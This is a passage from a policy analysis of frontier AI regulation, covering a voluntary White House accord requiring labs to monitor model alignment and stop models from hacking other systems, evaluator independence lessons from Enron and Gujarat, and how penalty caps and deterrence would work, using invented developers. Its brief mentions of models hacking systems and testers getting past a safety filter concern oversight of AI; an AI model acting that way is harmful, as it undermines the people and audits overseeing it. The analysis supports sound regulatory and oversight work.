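Under the commitment, each company is to adopt internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model does what its developer intends), and give the staff responsible enough power to keep models from hacking into other systems. Each is also to bring in an outside auditor and have an independent committee of its board review progress. The administration announced no means of enforcement. Duball reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing.

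The September text had no dates. Officials from the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, met the six companies on December 3 and agreed on some deadlines. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that the companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the same day.

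*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company that misses a date faces no penalty, and one that signs a contract on December 31 has met the deadline even if the auditor's first report takes two years. The companies also had only four weeks from the meeting to find an auditor, which favors organizations they already know. The accord may still be useful because these companies will have to negotiate an auditor's access before any federal law requires it.

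| Law or plan | Outsider's job | Who picks the outsider | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Compliance audit, plus an IVO's assessment for the largest developers | The developer | Pending in a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Assessment by an IVO | The government | Not passed |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance audit | The developer | Enacted |
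| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Audits of compliance with state law, but no duty to have one | Whoever orders the audit | Enacted; registry due by January 2029 |
| California AB 1 | Oversight from inside the company | The state | Introduced December 7 |
| White House accord | Monitoring model safety | The developer | Voluntary |

### How Enron's auditor failed

Enron, an American energy company, paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit in 2000 and another $27 million for consulting and other services. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to drop Enron because of its risky accounting. They noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year and kept the client. Carl Bass, an Andersen specialist, had objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron's managers complained about him, and in March Andersen took him off Enron matters. In November Enron admitted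 that it had overstated its profits by $586 million over four years, and in December it filed for bankruptcy.

Enron's fees made up less than 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the Houston partners who ran the account depended on Enron far more than the firm did. An AI evaluator could be in a weaker position than either the firm or those partners. If an organization with a budget of $20 million earned $8 million from Corvane, losing that contract would cost it 40 percent of its income. Its managers would know that a harsh report might lose them the contract, so Corvane would not have to ask for a favorable one.

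The FRONTIER Act's ban on result-based fees for compliance auditors would not prevent this, because Corvane could pay in full for a critical report and then hire someone else the next year. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions would rule out Andersen's consulting work but still allow an ordinary fee from the company under evaluation.

### Too few qualified evaluators

Demand for evaluators is growing quickly. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, Ziosi et al. (2026) find that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

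The report's list of contributors shows how small this field is. By the time the report appeared, one member of the writing group had moved to Anthropic, another had moved to the California office that receives developers' risk summaries, and an adviser had joined OpenAI. None of these moves is improper, but an evaluator who hopes to work at Anthropic has a reason to be gentle with it. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors, but in a field this small, long ones would also keep out some of the best-qualified people.

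Having few evaluators also makes them hard to punish. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002 because its staff had destroyed Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, but by then the firm had lost nearly all its clients, leaving four large accounting firms instead of five. That year prosecutors settled with one of the four, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters instead of putting it on trial, partly because they feared losing another large firm. If only four organizations could test for biological risks, revoking one license would remove a quarter of the country's testing capacity.

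The July bill eases the shortage by letting an IVO hire specialist subcontractors, who must meet the same conflict-of-interest rules. A firm with good auditors but no biologists could still qualify.

### Redacted findings and routine audits

Under the July bill, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of each IVO report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer chooses what to redact, but may remove only what is reasonably necessary to protect interests such as trade secrets or public safety. Federal officials can ask for the full version, and they and participating state attorneys general can request a review of any redaction. Journalists and researchers have no such right, and the bill exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests.

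Some redactions are necessary, since a detailed account of how testers got past Corvane's filter would help anyone else trying to do the same. Anthropic's June framework sensibly calls for the evaluator to publish its own review of the developer's risk report, including whether the redactions were appropriate and whether the evaluator disagreed with the developer's conclusions. Readers could then find out that the report left out something important without seeing the sensitive details.

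Confidentiality rules can also keep a finding from the government. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*, a 2025 version of the bill let auditors disclose a client's information in a few situations, such as under a subpoena, in reply to a regulator's official inquiry or for peer review. An auditor who may only answer questions has to wait until an official asks. The FRONTIER Act's referral duty is better for urgent dangers because the IVO must report them without being asked.

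Audits also lose value if the auditor uses the same 50 questions every year, because Corvane's staff will learn to prepare for them and the audit will eventually measure mostly how well they prepare. Brundage and colleagues worry about audits becoming a "checkbox exercise" and want auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's. An evaluator could keep half of its tests each year for comparison and replace the rest without notice.

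### Random assignment and pooled fees

After Enron, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, but it let companies keep paying their own auditors. Congress also created a board to inspect audit firms, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) changed the rules for a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also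 rewarded auditors for accuracy. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Unlike a reading of chimney smoke, which a second inspector can check, an opinion on whether a safety framework is adequate has no true value to compare it with. The lesson probably applies best to model testing, where another team can repeat the sessions.

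Random assignment would stop Corvane from shopping for a lenient evaluator. It would also be better than letting officials choose, since they could send a friendly evaluator to a favored company and a hostile one to a critic of the administration. But a lottery has to exclude evaluators with conflicts of interest, and Corvane could exploit that. If it feared one of four qualified organizations, it could disqualify that organization for years by hiring it for a small consulting job. Letting evaluators give up such work and return to the lottery within a few months would make this tactic less useful.

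Pooled fees address an evaluator's financial dependence on the developer it reviews. If five developers with combined revenue of $40 billion paid 0.25 percent of it into a fund, the fund would have $100 million a year, including $20 million from Corvane, which could not reduce its payment by falling out with an evaluator. A levy on AI spending would be better, because a levy on revenue would collect nothing from Tessaly. Anthropic's framework also suggests pooled or government funding. Meta has a single-company version of this arrangement, a trust through which it funds the Oversight Board that reviews its content decisions. In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) draws on experience as a member of that board to assess what effective AI oversight would require. Whoever sets the size of a fund can still underfund it, so a law should fix the rate of the levy instead of leaving it to a yearly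 negotiation.

### Rotation and liability

Rotating evaluators limits how close an evaluator and a company can become. American rules make the lead partner on an audit step down after five years, and EU rules generally require a listed company to change audit firms after ten. But if a new IVO needs three months to learn Corvane's systems and serves for two years, it spends an eighth of its term learning, and Corvane releases at least one model during those three months. Changing the lead assessor every few years while keeping the same organization would lose less knowledge, but it would not help if the organization itself depended on Corvane's fees.

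The July bill removes most of the liability that would give evaluators a financial reason to be careful. A licensed IVO could lose its license for carelessness, but it is immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed, unless its own willful misconduct caused death or serious injury and the victim can prove this by clear and convincing evidence.

The immunity matters because few organizations would apply for a license if they faced full liability. A catastrophe under the bill can mean $1 billion in damage, and an organization with a $20 million budget could neither pay that nor easily insure against it. But the bill could protect careful evaluators without protecting negligent ones. It could cap an IVO's liability at, for example, five times its annual fee. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting auditors only if they follow established best practice.

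Repeat checks may do more than lawsuits, because they can catch bad work before anyone gets hurt. If a second evaluator repeated a random one in five assessments, an IVO that did ten careless ones would have about a 90 percent chance of having at least one of them rechecked. The July text already allows this by giving the Under Secretary the power to order extra assessments. Combined with a lottery and a common fund, repeat checks would come close to what worked in Gujarat.

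## Setting the size of a penalty

When an evaluator or investigator has shown that a developer broke the law, a judge or regulator decides how much the developer should pay. Legislators usually set only the maximum, which can be a sum per violation or per day, a share of the model's training cost, or a share of the company's revenue.

Three invented developers show how much the choice matters. Ostrel has $20 billion in annual revenue and spent $500 million on computing power for its latest training run. Tessaly, the start-up with no revenue, spent $200 million on its run. Halvering Group is a conglomerate with $400 billion in annual revenue. Its AI subsidiary accounts for $2 billion of that revenue and spent $1 billion on its latest run.

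### A sum for each violation

California's SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The penalty applies when a company fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own safety framework. One million dollars is 0.005 percent of Ostrel's annual revenue and 0.00025 percent of Halvering's.

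The penalty applies only to developers above the law's revenue threshold. Tessaly must still publish a transparency report, but the law sets no fine if it doesn't.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 had maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. Negotiations with the governor cut these to $1 million and $3 million. The June version covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power, which would have included Tessaly, but the amended law uses a $500 million revenue threshold instead. As a result, Ostrel's maximum penalty for a first violation fell by 90 percent, and Tessaly could not be fined at all.

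A fixed sum is easy to apply, because nobody has to argue about the company's accounts. But it shrinks relative to a growing company.

### A sum for each day

Under the federal Great American AI Act draft, a developer could owe up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The Future of Privacy Forum lists the penalty structure among the draft's differences from the state laws.

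The July FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House has the same maximum fine for breaches of its transparency rules and of most duties connected with IVOs. If Ostrel published a required report 90 days late, its maximum fine would be $90 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53 if a court treated the delay as one violation.

Some breaches have their own penalties. A large developer must file a yearly statement of its owners and contacts, and the penalty for operating without one is a fixed $10,000 a day, which a judge cannot lower. The general penalty of up to $1 million a day also applies to any violation of the same section, and the bill makes no exception for a missing statement. A court would probably apply the more specific rule, but adding a short exception to the bill would remove the doubt.

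The bill's list of finable IVO duties omits the duty to keep assessment records for five years and the duty to give officials an unredacted assessment on request. The Attorney General could ask a court to order compliance with either duty, but the bill sets no fine for the original breach.

Defying an emergency order carries the largest fine, up to $10 million per violation per day. An order also binds affiliates, so if Ostrel and two affiliates all kept a suspended model running, the maximum would be at least $30 million a day. A willful violation is also a crime, with a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. An executive who told staff to ignore the order could face that sentence.

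Daily penalties give a developer a reason to fix a problem quickly, but they can build up before anyone notices. Colorado officials fined Dami Hospitality, which ran a Denver motel, a few hundred dollars for each day it went without workers' compensation insurance. The fines covered several years and totaled $841,200. In 2019 the Colorado Supreme Court told lower courts to ask whether each day's fine was excessive, rather than the total. A frontier AI law could avoid such surprises by requiring officials to warn the developer before daily fines start, unless the developer hid the violation.

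### A share of the training cost

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have capped some penalties for a first violation at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and at 30 percent for later violations. Courts would have calculated that cost from average cloud prices at the time of training, so a developer that owned its chips or had negotiated a discount could not have claimed a lower cost.

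For Ostrel's $500 million run, the caps would be $50 million and $150 million. For Tessaly, they would be $20 million and $60 million. The main advantage of this method is that it can penalize a company like Tessaly, which sells nothing.

These percentages applied only if the violation harmed people or property, involved theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A false report that hurt nobody would usually not have qualified. For cloud providers and auditors, the bill instead capped penalties at $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for a later one, and $10 million in total for related violations.

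The cost of the final training run is a poor measure of a model's danger or its developer's wealth. It leaves out salaries, data and earlier experiments, and it falls as training methods improve. Suppose Ostrel distilled its $500 million model into a smaller one for $20 million, and a law that covered the smaller model used SB 1047's percentages. The cap for a first violation involving the smaller model would be $2 million, even if that model had most of the larger one's skills and many more customers.

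### A share of revenue

Article 101 of the EU AI Act caps fines at 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the European Commission could fine Ostrel up to $600 million. The Commission can fine a provider that, intentionally or negligently, breaks the Act's rules, withholds or misstates requested information, refuses access for an evaluation, or ignores a measure the Commission has requested.

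Article 99 of the Act sets fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover for banned uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring. News reports often give this 7 percent as the Act's maximum. A frontier developer could face that fine for running a banned system, but not for skipping a risk assessment of its model.

The American state laws and the July FRONTIER Act use fixed dollar amounts, but Anthropic has proposed penalties based on revenue. Its June framework recommends that penalties "escalate with repeated violations and scale with global annual revenue", though Anthropic names no percentage. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* links such penalties to a government power to block or deter the release of dangerous models.

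Neither of the newest federal bills, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, has a confirmed revenue percentage. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs promised civil penalties when it announced the SAFE AI Act's outline, but did not give an amount.

Revenue roughly tracks what a company can pay, but it doesn't account for costs. If Halvering makes most of its money from supermarkets and keeps three cents of each dollar as profit, a fine of 3 percent of revenue would take a full year's profit. The same fine would take only a tenth of a year's profit from a software company with a 30 percent margin. Basing fines on profit would correct for this, but many AI developers lose money, and a company can reduce its reported profit more easily than its revenue.

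### The formulas applied to three developers

The table gives the maximum penalty under each formula. The FRONTIER figures are for one violation lasting 30 days, and the EU figures for Halvering are based on the whole group's revenue.

| Formula | Ostrel | Tessaly | Halvering |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | No penalty | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 text, first / later violation | $10 million / $30 million | $10 million / $30 million | $10 million / $30 million |
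| RAISE Act, as amended, first / later violation | $1 million / $3 million | No penalty | $1 million / $3 million |
| SB 1047, first / later violation | $50 million / $150 million | $20 million / $60 million | $100 million / $300 million |
| FRONTIER Act, missing transparency report | $30 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order | $300 million | $300 million | $300 million |
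| EU AI Act, Article 101 | $600 million | €15 million | $12 billion |
| EU AI Act, Article 99, banned practices only | $1.4 billion | €35 million, or zero if it counts as a small company | $28 billion |

The FRONTIER Act's daily fine would take 600 days to reach the EU maximum for Ostrel and almost 33 years for Halvering. For Tessaly, it would pass €15 million in under three weeks. A fixed daily fine in dollars is therefore strict for the start-up and mild for the conglomerate, while the EU formula has the opposite effect.

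A legislature could combine the two methods. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, allows daily penalties of up to 5 percent of a company's average daily worldwide turnover to enforce certain orders. At that rate, Ostrel would owe up to $2.7 million a day and Halvering up to $55 million. Tessaly would owe nothing, so a law for frontier developers would need a fixed minimum for the daily cap as well.

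### Group or subsidiary revenue

Halvering's cap under Article 101 would be $12 billion if the Commission used the group's revenue and $60 million if it used only the AI subsidiary's. Article 101 refers to the provider's turnover and does not mention a parent company.

In a February 2025 ruling in a case against ILVA, a Danish furniture retailer, the EU's Court of Justice held that the maximum data protection fine depends on the revenue of the whole undertaking, meaning all the companies that act as one economic unit. The Commission could argue for the same approach under the AI Act. Halvering could answer that Article 101 refers to the provider, not the undertaking.

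A fine based only on the subsidiary's revenue is easy to shrink. Halvering could have its AI subsidiary supply models to its other businesses for free, so that the profits appeared elsewhere in the group. It could also put its riskiest model in a new company with no sales. SB 1047 would have required courts to disregard the legal separation between such companies if the group had set it up unreasonably to avoid liability and it would prevent the state from collecting.

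The group's revenue can also be too broad a base. A draft statute by AI policy writer Dean W. Ball counts one company as another's affiliate if it owns or controls at least 25 percent of the other's voting interests. Suppose an investor with $250 billion in revenue held 26 percent of Tessaly's votes. If a penalty law combined that definition with a 3 percent cap, Tessaly's maximum penalty would rise from zero to $7.5 billion, even though the investor could not run the company alone. The law could avoid this by counting a parent's revenue only if the parent actually controls the developer.

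Anthropic's framework would cover companies based partly on their AI revenue but scale fines with global annual revenue, and it doesn't specify whether that includes the parent company's revenue. Halvering's AI subsidiary would be covered because of its own $2 billion in revenue, but the fine might depend on Halvering's full $400 billion.

### Worldwide or local revenue

If a quarter of Ostrel's sales were in the EU, a cap of 3 percent of EU revenue would be $150 million, compared with $600 million for 3 percent of worldwide revenue. Local revenue reflects how much a company gains from the market whose rules it broke. But a model can cause harm in a country where its developer sells very little, and a multinational has some choice over which country it books a sale in.

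Basing fines on worldwide revenue becomes a problem when several governments penalize the same conduct. If ten jurisdictions each fined Ostrel 3 percent of its worldwide revenue over one false safety report, the total would be $6 billion, or 30 percent of its annual revenue. A statute could require each regulator to take account of fines the company has already paid elsewhere for the same act.

An American state that used worldwide revenue to set the fine for a local violation would face a further objection. In *State Farm v. Campbell*, a 2003 case on punitive damages, the Supreme Court held that a state generally may not punish a company for its conduct in other states. Such a fine would not necessarily do that, but Ostrel would probably argue that it did.

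The size of a revenue-based cap also depends on how sales through other companies are counted. Suppose customers buy $5 billion of access to Ostrel's models through a cloud company that keeps 20 percent. Ostrel might record $5 billion as revenue or only the $4 billion it receives, depending on its contracts and accounting rules. The difference changes a 3 percent cap by $30 million, so a law should specify which figure to use.

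### Which year's revenue

AI companies can grow so fast that the choice of which year's revenue to use affects the penalty cap more than the choice of percentage does. Suppose Ostrel has $20 billion in revenue in 2026, breaks a rule in early 2027, and has $50 billion in revenue in 2028. Regulators decide the case in 2029. A 3 percent cap would be $600 million based on the year before the violation and $1.5 billion based on the year before the decision.

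Article 101 uses "the preceding financial year", and courts interpret a similar phrase in EU competition law as the year before the decision. Revenue from that year better reflects what the company can pay. Using the year before the violation would let managers work out the cap when they decide whether to comply.

A company may also have shrunk or sold its business by the time of the decision. Britannia Alloys, a British member of a zinc phosphate cartel, had sold its zinc phosphate business and had no turnover in the year before the Commission's decision. The Commission instead used turnover from the company's last full year of normal business, and the Court of Justice upheld this in 2007. A frontier AI law could provide for such cases by basing the penalty on the highest annual revenue between the violation and the decision.

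### Floors and caps

Article 101 sets €15 million as the lowest possible cap on a fine, not as a minimum fine. The Commission could fine Tessaly any amount up to €15 million, or nothing.

Under Article 99, fines for small and medium-sized companies are capped at the lower, rather than the higher, of a fixed sum and a percentage of revenue. A laboratory with fewer than 250 staff and no sales can meet the EU's definition of such a company even if investors have given it billions. Its maximum fine for a banned practice would then be zero, because the cap would be 7 percent of its revenue. Article 101 has no such exception for smaller companies.

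The 2025 Hawley-Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Congress sets a minimum penalty of $1 million a day. A developer that failed to comply for 60 days would owe at least $60 million, whether it was Tessaly or Halvering. A minimum prevents regulators from settling for a token amount. But it also prevents a judge from being lenient with a small company that made an honest mistake, which could make the judge reluctant to find a violation at all.

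For a company like Tessaly, the maximum penalty should be based on AI spending rather than revenue. A law could set the maximum at $15 million, 3 percent of group revenue or 3 percent of annual AI spending, whichever is highest. Tessaly spent $1.5 billion on AI last year, so its maximum would be $45 million. Each company's maximum could also limit the total it owes in daily fines. At $1 million a day, Tessaly would reach its limit after 45 days and Ostrel after at least 600.

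### What counts as one violation

When a law multiplies a fixed sum by the number of violations, the method of counting violations can affect the penalty more than the sum does. Suppose Ostrel's transparency report contains three false figures and covers a model sold in four versions. A court could count one violation for the report, three for the figures, four for the versions or twelve for every combination of figure and version. The maximum penalty under SB 53 would range from $1 million to $12 million, depending on the count.

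Per-violation penalties can add up to very large sums. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. State consumer law allowed up to $2,500 per violation, and the total came from roughly 240,000 violations at $1,250 each. SB 53's penalties mostly concern documents sent to the state or published once, so a court is unlikely to count every reader of a report as a separate violation, but an explicit rule against doing so would make the law clearer.

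When penalties are counted daily, the maximum depends on when each violation ends. Corvane, in the example at the start, published a false test result and released a model in breach of its own framework. It probably breaches the framework again each day it sells the model. But the July FRONTIER text prohibits knowingly *making* a false statement, which Corvane arguably did only once. If the report stayed uncorrected and the model stayed on sale for 60 days, the maximum penalty would be $120 million if both violations continued, and $61 million if the false statement ended on the day of publication. A drafter who wants companies to correct false reports should state that the violation continues until they do.

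A law that sets higher fines for repeat violations also needs to define what counts as a repeat. Suppose Ostrel fails to report three incidents in one month after New York's amended law takes effect. If the second and third failures count as repeat violations, the maximum total fine is $7 million. If a violation counts as a repeat only when a court has already ruled on an earlier one, the maximum is $3 million. Waiting for a ruling gives the company a clear warning, but a case can take years, and Ostrel might break the rule many times before the first judgment.

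### From the maximum to the actual fine

Actual fines are usually far below the maximum. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates large online platforms and generally caps fines at 10 percent of worldwide turnover. Apple's revenue in its previous financial year was about $391 billion, close to Halvering's, so the cap was about $39 billion and the fine was less than 0.2 percent of revenue.

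Article 101 directs the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the violation, whether the fine is proportionate, and any commitments the developer has made, including those in a code of practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The only factor SB 53 lists is the severity of the violation. The July FRONTIER Act lists no factors for its civil penalties, so a judge can choose almost any amount up to the maximum.

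A frontier AI regulator could adapt the method EU competition officials use to set fines. They start with a percentage of the company's sales of the affected product, up to 30 percent, and multiply it by the number of years the violation lasted. They then raise the amount for repeat offenses or obstruction and lower it for limited involvement or cooperation. The company's total revenue determines the maximum. If the regulator used 10 percent of AI sales for a two-year violation, Halvering's fine would start at $400 million, well below its $12 billion cap under Article 101. Starting from AI sales reduces the problem of fining supermarkets for an AI subsidiary's mistake. Tessaly would need a different starting point, such as its spending on the model.

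American courts also limit fines under the Constitution's ban on excessive ones. In 1998 the U.S. Supreme Court refused to let the government keep $357,144 in cash that Hosep Bajakajian had tried to take out of the country without reporting it. The Court found the forfeiture grossly disproportional because the money was legal and his only crime was failing to report it. The Court has not decided whether the ban protects corporations, though Colorado's Supreme Court held in the Dami case that it does.

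Ostrel could make a similar argument if a judge fined it $600 million for submitting a report a week late. A law with different caps for different violations would be easier to defend. It could allow up to 0.1 percent of revenue for a late document, which is $20 million for Ostrel, and keep the 3 percent cap for hiding a dangerous test result or releasing a model despite an order not to.

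## Whether penalties scaled to revenue deter

Whether a fine deters a developer depends on how large it is relative to the gain from breaking the rule, and on how likely the developer is to have to pay it. Even a $600 million fine can cost less than obeying the law.

### The deterrence condition

If a developer gains G from a breach, and a regulator has a chance p of discovering the breach and collecting a fine F, the developer will pay p × F on average. The fine deters if this amount is greater than G, so F must be greater than G ÷ p.

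Suppose Ostrel, the invented developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, could make an extra $1 billion in profit by skipping a required review and releasing a model several months early. If p, the probability of being fined, is 0.25, the fine must exceed $4 billion, or 20 percent of Ostrel's revenue, to deter the company. A 3 percent ceiling like the one in the EU AI Act would limit the fine to $600 million.

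| Chance that Ostrel has to pay | Fine needed | Share of Ostrel's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $10 billion | 50 percent |
| 25 percent | $4 billion | 20 percent |
| 50 percent | $2 billion | 10 percent |
| 100 percent | $1 billion | 5 percent |

A 3 percent ceiling on penalties would be too low to deter this breach even if the regulator caught every breach. If the chance of being caught is 25 percent, the ceiling deters only gains below $150 million. If a new model adds 10 percent to Ostrel's revenue and nearly all of that is profit, Ostrel would make $150 million from it in about 27 days. The ceiling would therefore deter Ostrel from skipping the review queue to release a model three weeks early, but not three months early.

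If a court also made Ostrel hand over its $1 billion profit whenever it lost, the fine needed to deter it would fall only to $3 billion, because Ostrel would still keep the whole profit three times out of four.

Nobody has measured p for frontier developers, but Bryant and Eckard (1991) estimated that American price-fixing cartels had at most a 13 to 17 percent chance of getting caught in a given year. The condition leaves out other costs of a breach, such as lost customers. It also assumes that managers estimate p correctly, and managers who think they will never get caught won't respond to a fine of any size.

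### Revenue, harm and the economists' objection

A percentage ceiling affects large and small companies about equally, and it rises with the industry without any new legislation.

Revenue can also be a rough measure of what a developer gains from a breach. If a head start raises every developer's sales by the same percentage, a company a tenth of Ostrel's size would gain $100 million from the same breach. The fine needed to deter it would be $400 million, again 20 percent of revenue. But revenue doesn't indicate the gain for a start-up like Tessaly, which has no revenue but might win its next round of investment by releasing first.

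Economists generally prefer to base fines on harm. Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that the best penalty depends on the harm an offense does and the chance of punishment. Polinsky and Shavell's *Punitive Damages* (1998) sets the fine at the harm divided by the chance that the offender has to pay, and concludes that a company's wealth should generally not affect it. In the earlier example, selling a model with a faulty filter for 45 days caused about 12 expected deaths, or $120 million in harm. With a 25 percent chance of punishment, the right fine would be $480 million, whatever the developer's size.

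On this view, wealth-based fines push large companies to spend too much to prevent small harms. Halvering, the hypothetical conglomerate whose 3 percent cap comes to $12 billion, might employ hundreds of people to make sure no document is ever late. A small company with a very low cap would spend too little to prevent large harms.

The objection applies more to basing the fine on revenue than to basing the ceiling on it. A law can set the ceiling as a percentage of revenue and require the regulator to set each fine below it based on the harm, the gain and the chance of detection. The ceiling still has to be high enough to allow the fine this calculation produces, and 3 percent of revenue often isn't.

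A fine based on harm can differ from one based on gain. A $480 million fine would cost Ostrel $120 million on average, so Ostrel would still break the rule to gain $1 billion. Much of the profit from a head start comes from customers who would otherwise have bought from a rival, so it enriches Ostrel without benefiting the public. If the $1 billion did measure a public benefit, an economist might accept the breach. A legislature that wants developers to obey the rule should base the fine on harm or gain, whichever is larger. Relying on gain alone is risky because, as Polinsky and Shavell showed in 1994, even a slight underestimate of the gain leaves the breach profitable, however much harm it does.

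In Becker's model, doubling the fine deters as much as doubling the chance of catching the offender, and it costs the government much less. This works only if the company can pay the fine.

### Harm larger than the company

An attack that killed 20,000 people would cause $200 billion in harm at $10 million per death. Suppose Ostrel's owners would lose $60 billion if it went bankrupt. They cannot lose more than that, so the other $140 billion has no effect on their decisions. Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 paper.

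Suppose the chance of such an attack is one in 200 a year, and a safeguard that costs $500 million a year would reduce it to one in 2,000. The safeguard would prevent $900 million of expected harm a year, so the public should want Ostrel to buy it. But it would reduce the owners' expected loss by only $270 million a year, so they would rather take the risk. No fine or damages award after the attack could change this, because the attack alone would use up everything the company owns.

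A penalty for the missing safeguard can work, because the government can impose it before anyone gets hurt. Ostrel saves $230 million a year by going without the safeguard, after allowing for its own risk of bankruptcy. At a 25 percent chance of punishment, a fine above $920 million would make the safeguard worth buying. That is 4.6 percent of revenue. Ostrel could pay it, but a 3 percent ceiling would not allow it. Fines for skipped tests and broken safety frameworks are therefore more useful against catastrophic risk than fines for the catastrophe itself.

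The problem is less severe for smaller disasters. Most US definitions of catastrophic risk start at around 50 deaths. At the same value per death, that comes to $500 million, which Ostrel could pay in full.

### What happened under other revenue-based laws

Legislators have capped fines at a percentage of revenue in laws on data protection, competition and online platforms. The table lists large fines under five such laws, with each fine's approximate share of the company's revenue.

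| Law | Ceiling, share of revenue | Large fine | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | 4 percent | Meta, €1.2 billion, 2023 | 1.1 percent |
| EU competition law | 10 percent | Google (Android), €4.34 billion, 2018 | 4.6 percent |
| EU Digital Markets Act | 10 percent, or 20 percent for repeat breaches | Apple, €500 million, 2025 | 0.15 percent |
| EU Digital Services Act | 6 percent | X, €120 million, 2025 | Not public |
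| China's competition law | 10 percent | Alibaba, 18.2 billion yuan, 2021 | 4 percent, domestic sales only |

The first three were the largest fines on a single company under those laws through 2025, but none reached half the ceiling. Regulators can also reduce a proposed fine during a case. The British data protection office proposed fining British Airways £183 million in 2019 over a data breach, then reduced this to £20 million after hearing the airline's objections and considering the pandemic.

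The US imposed a larger share of revenue without using a percentage formula. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) $5 billion, about 9 percent of its 2018 revenue, for breaking an earlier privacy order. The law set a fixed sum for each violation, which could add up to a large total because Facebook had so many users.

Appeals delay payment and sometimes cancel it. Google lost its final appeal against a €2.42 billion fine over its shopping service in 2024, seven years after the European Commission's decision. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, but a court annulled the fine in 2022 and the Court of Justice confirmed the annulment in 2024. By then the Commission had imposed a smaller fine for part of the same conduct. If Ostrel could earn 10 percent a year on its money, it could cover a $4 billion fine due in seven years by setting aside about $2 billion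 today. Charging interest during the appeal, as the Commission does, offsets part of the benefit of delay.

The evidence on whether these penalties change companies' conduct is mixed. Garrett Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) counted the outside technology companies that websites shared visitors' data with. The number fell by about 15 percent when the GDPR took effect in May 2018, but it had returned to its earlier level by the end of the year, before any regulator had imposed a large fine. The threat of a penalty of up to 4 percent of revenue seems to have worked only until websites noticed that nobody was enforcing it.

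In competition law, Connor and Lande (2012) estimated that all US sanctions on cartels combined, including damages and prison, were only 9 to 21 percent of the level needed to deter them.

The changes a regulator orders can matter more than the fine. Russia fined Google under $10 million in its own Android case, a tiny fraction of the European fine. Both cases led Google to offer phone users a choice of search engine. Decarolis, Li and Paternollo found in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* that Google's share of searches barely changed in Europe but fell much more in Russia, where the remedy was different and Google had a strong local rival.

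Apple's €500 million fine came with a 60-day deadline, after which the Commission could add daily penalties. Apple announced new terms for app developers on the last day, while appealing the fine. The threat of daily penalties probably did more to prompt the new terms than the fine, which was 0.15 percent of Apple's revenue.

None of these studies compares the same rule with and without a revenue formula, so they cannot show how much the formula adds to deterrence. Actual fines have fallen below the ceilings, which shows that raising a ceiling does not guarantee larger fines.

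### A simulation of false declarations

Companies rarely reveal when they have lied to a regulator, so deVadoss (2026) simulated the decision whether to lie in *Conformance as a Distribution*. In the simulation, a company declares what mix of tasks its AI system will handle. An auditor then draws 400 tests in those proportions and certifies the system if it fails no more than 11. The rule is meant to exclude systems that fail at least 5 percent of the time. The company can improve its chances of certification by overstating the share of easy tasks.

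An enforcer later compares the declared mix with the tasks the system handled. The charge is the sum of the squared gaps between declared and actual shares, multiplied by a penalty weight, where a weight of 1 equals the value of the certificate. If half of a system's tasks are hard and the company declares that only a tenth are, the shares of hard and easy tasks are each off by 0.4, and the sum is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. At a weight of 1, the lie costs 32 percent of the certificate's value, so it is profitable if it raises the chance of passing by more than 32 percentage points. At a weight of 5, it costs 160 percent of the certificate's value and can never be profitable.

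deVadoss ran 500 artificial cases, each with eight kinds of task. In 421 of them, the system was too unreliable to deserve a certificate.

| Penalty weight | Undeserving systems certified | Companies that told the full truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.7 percent | 2.4 percent |
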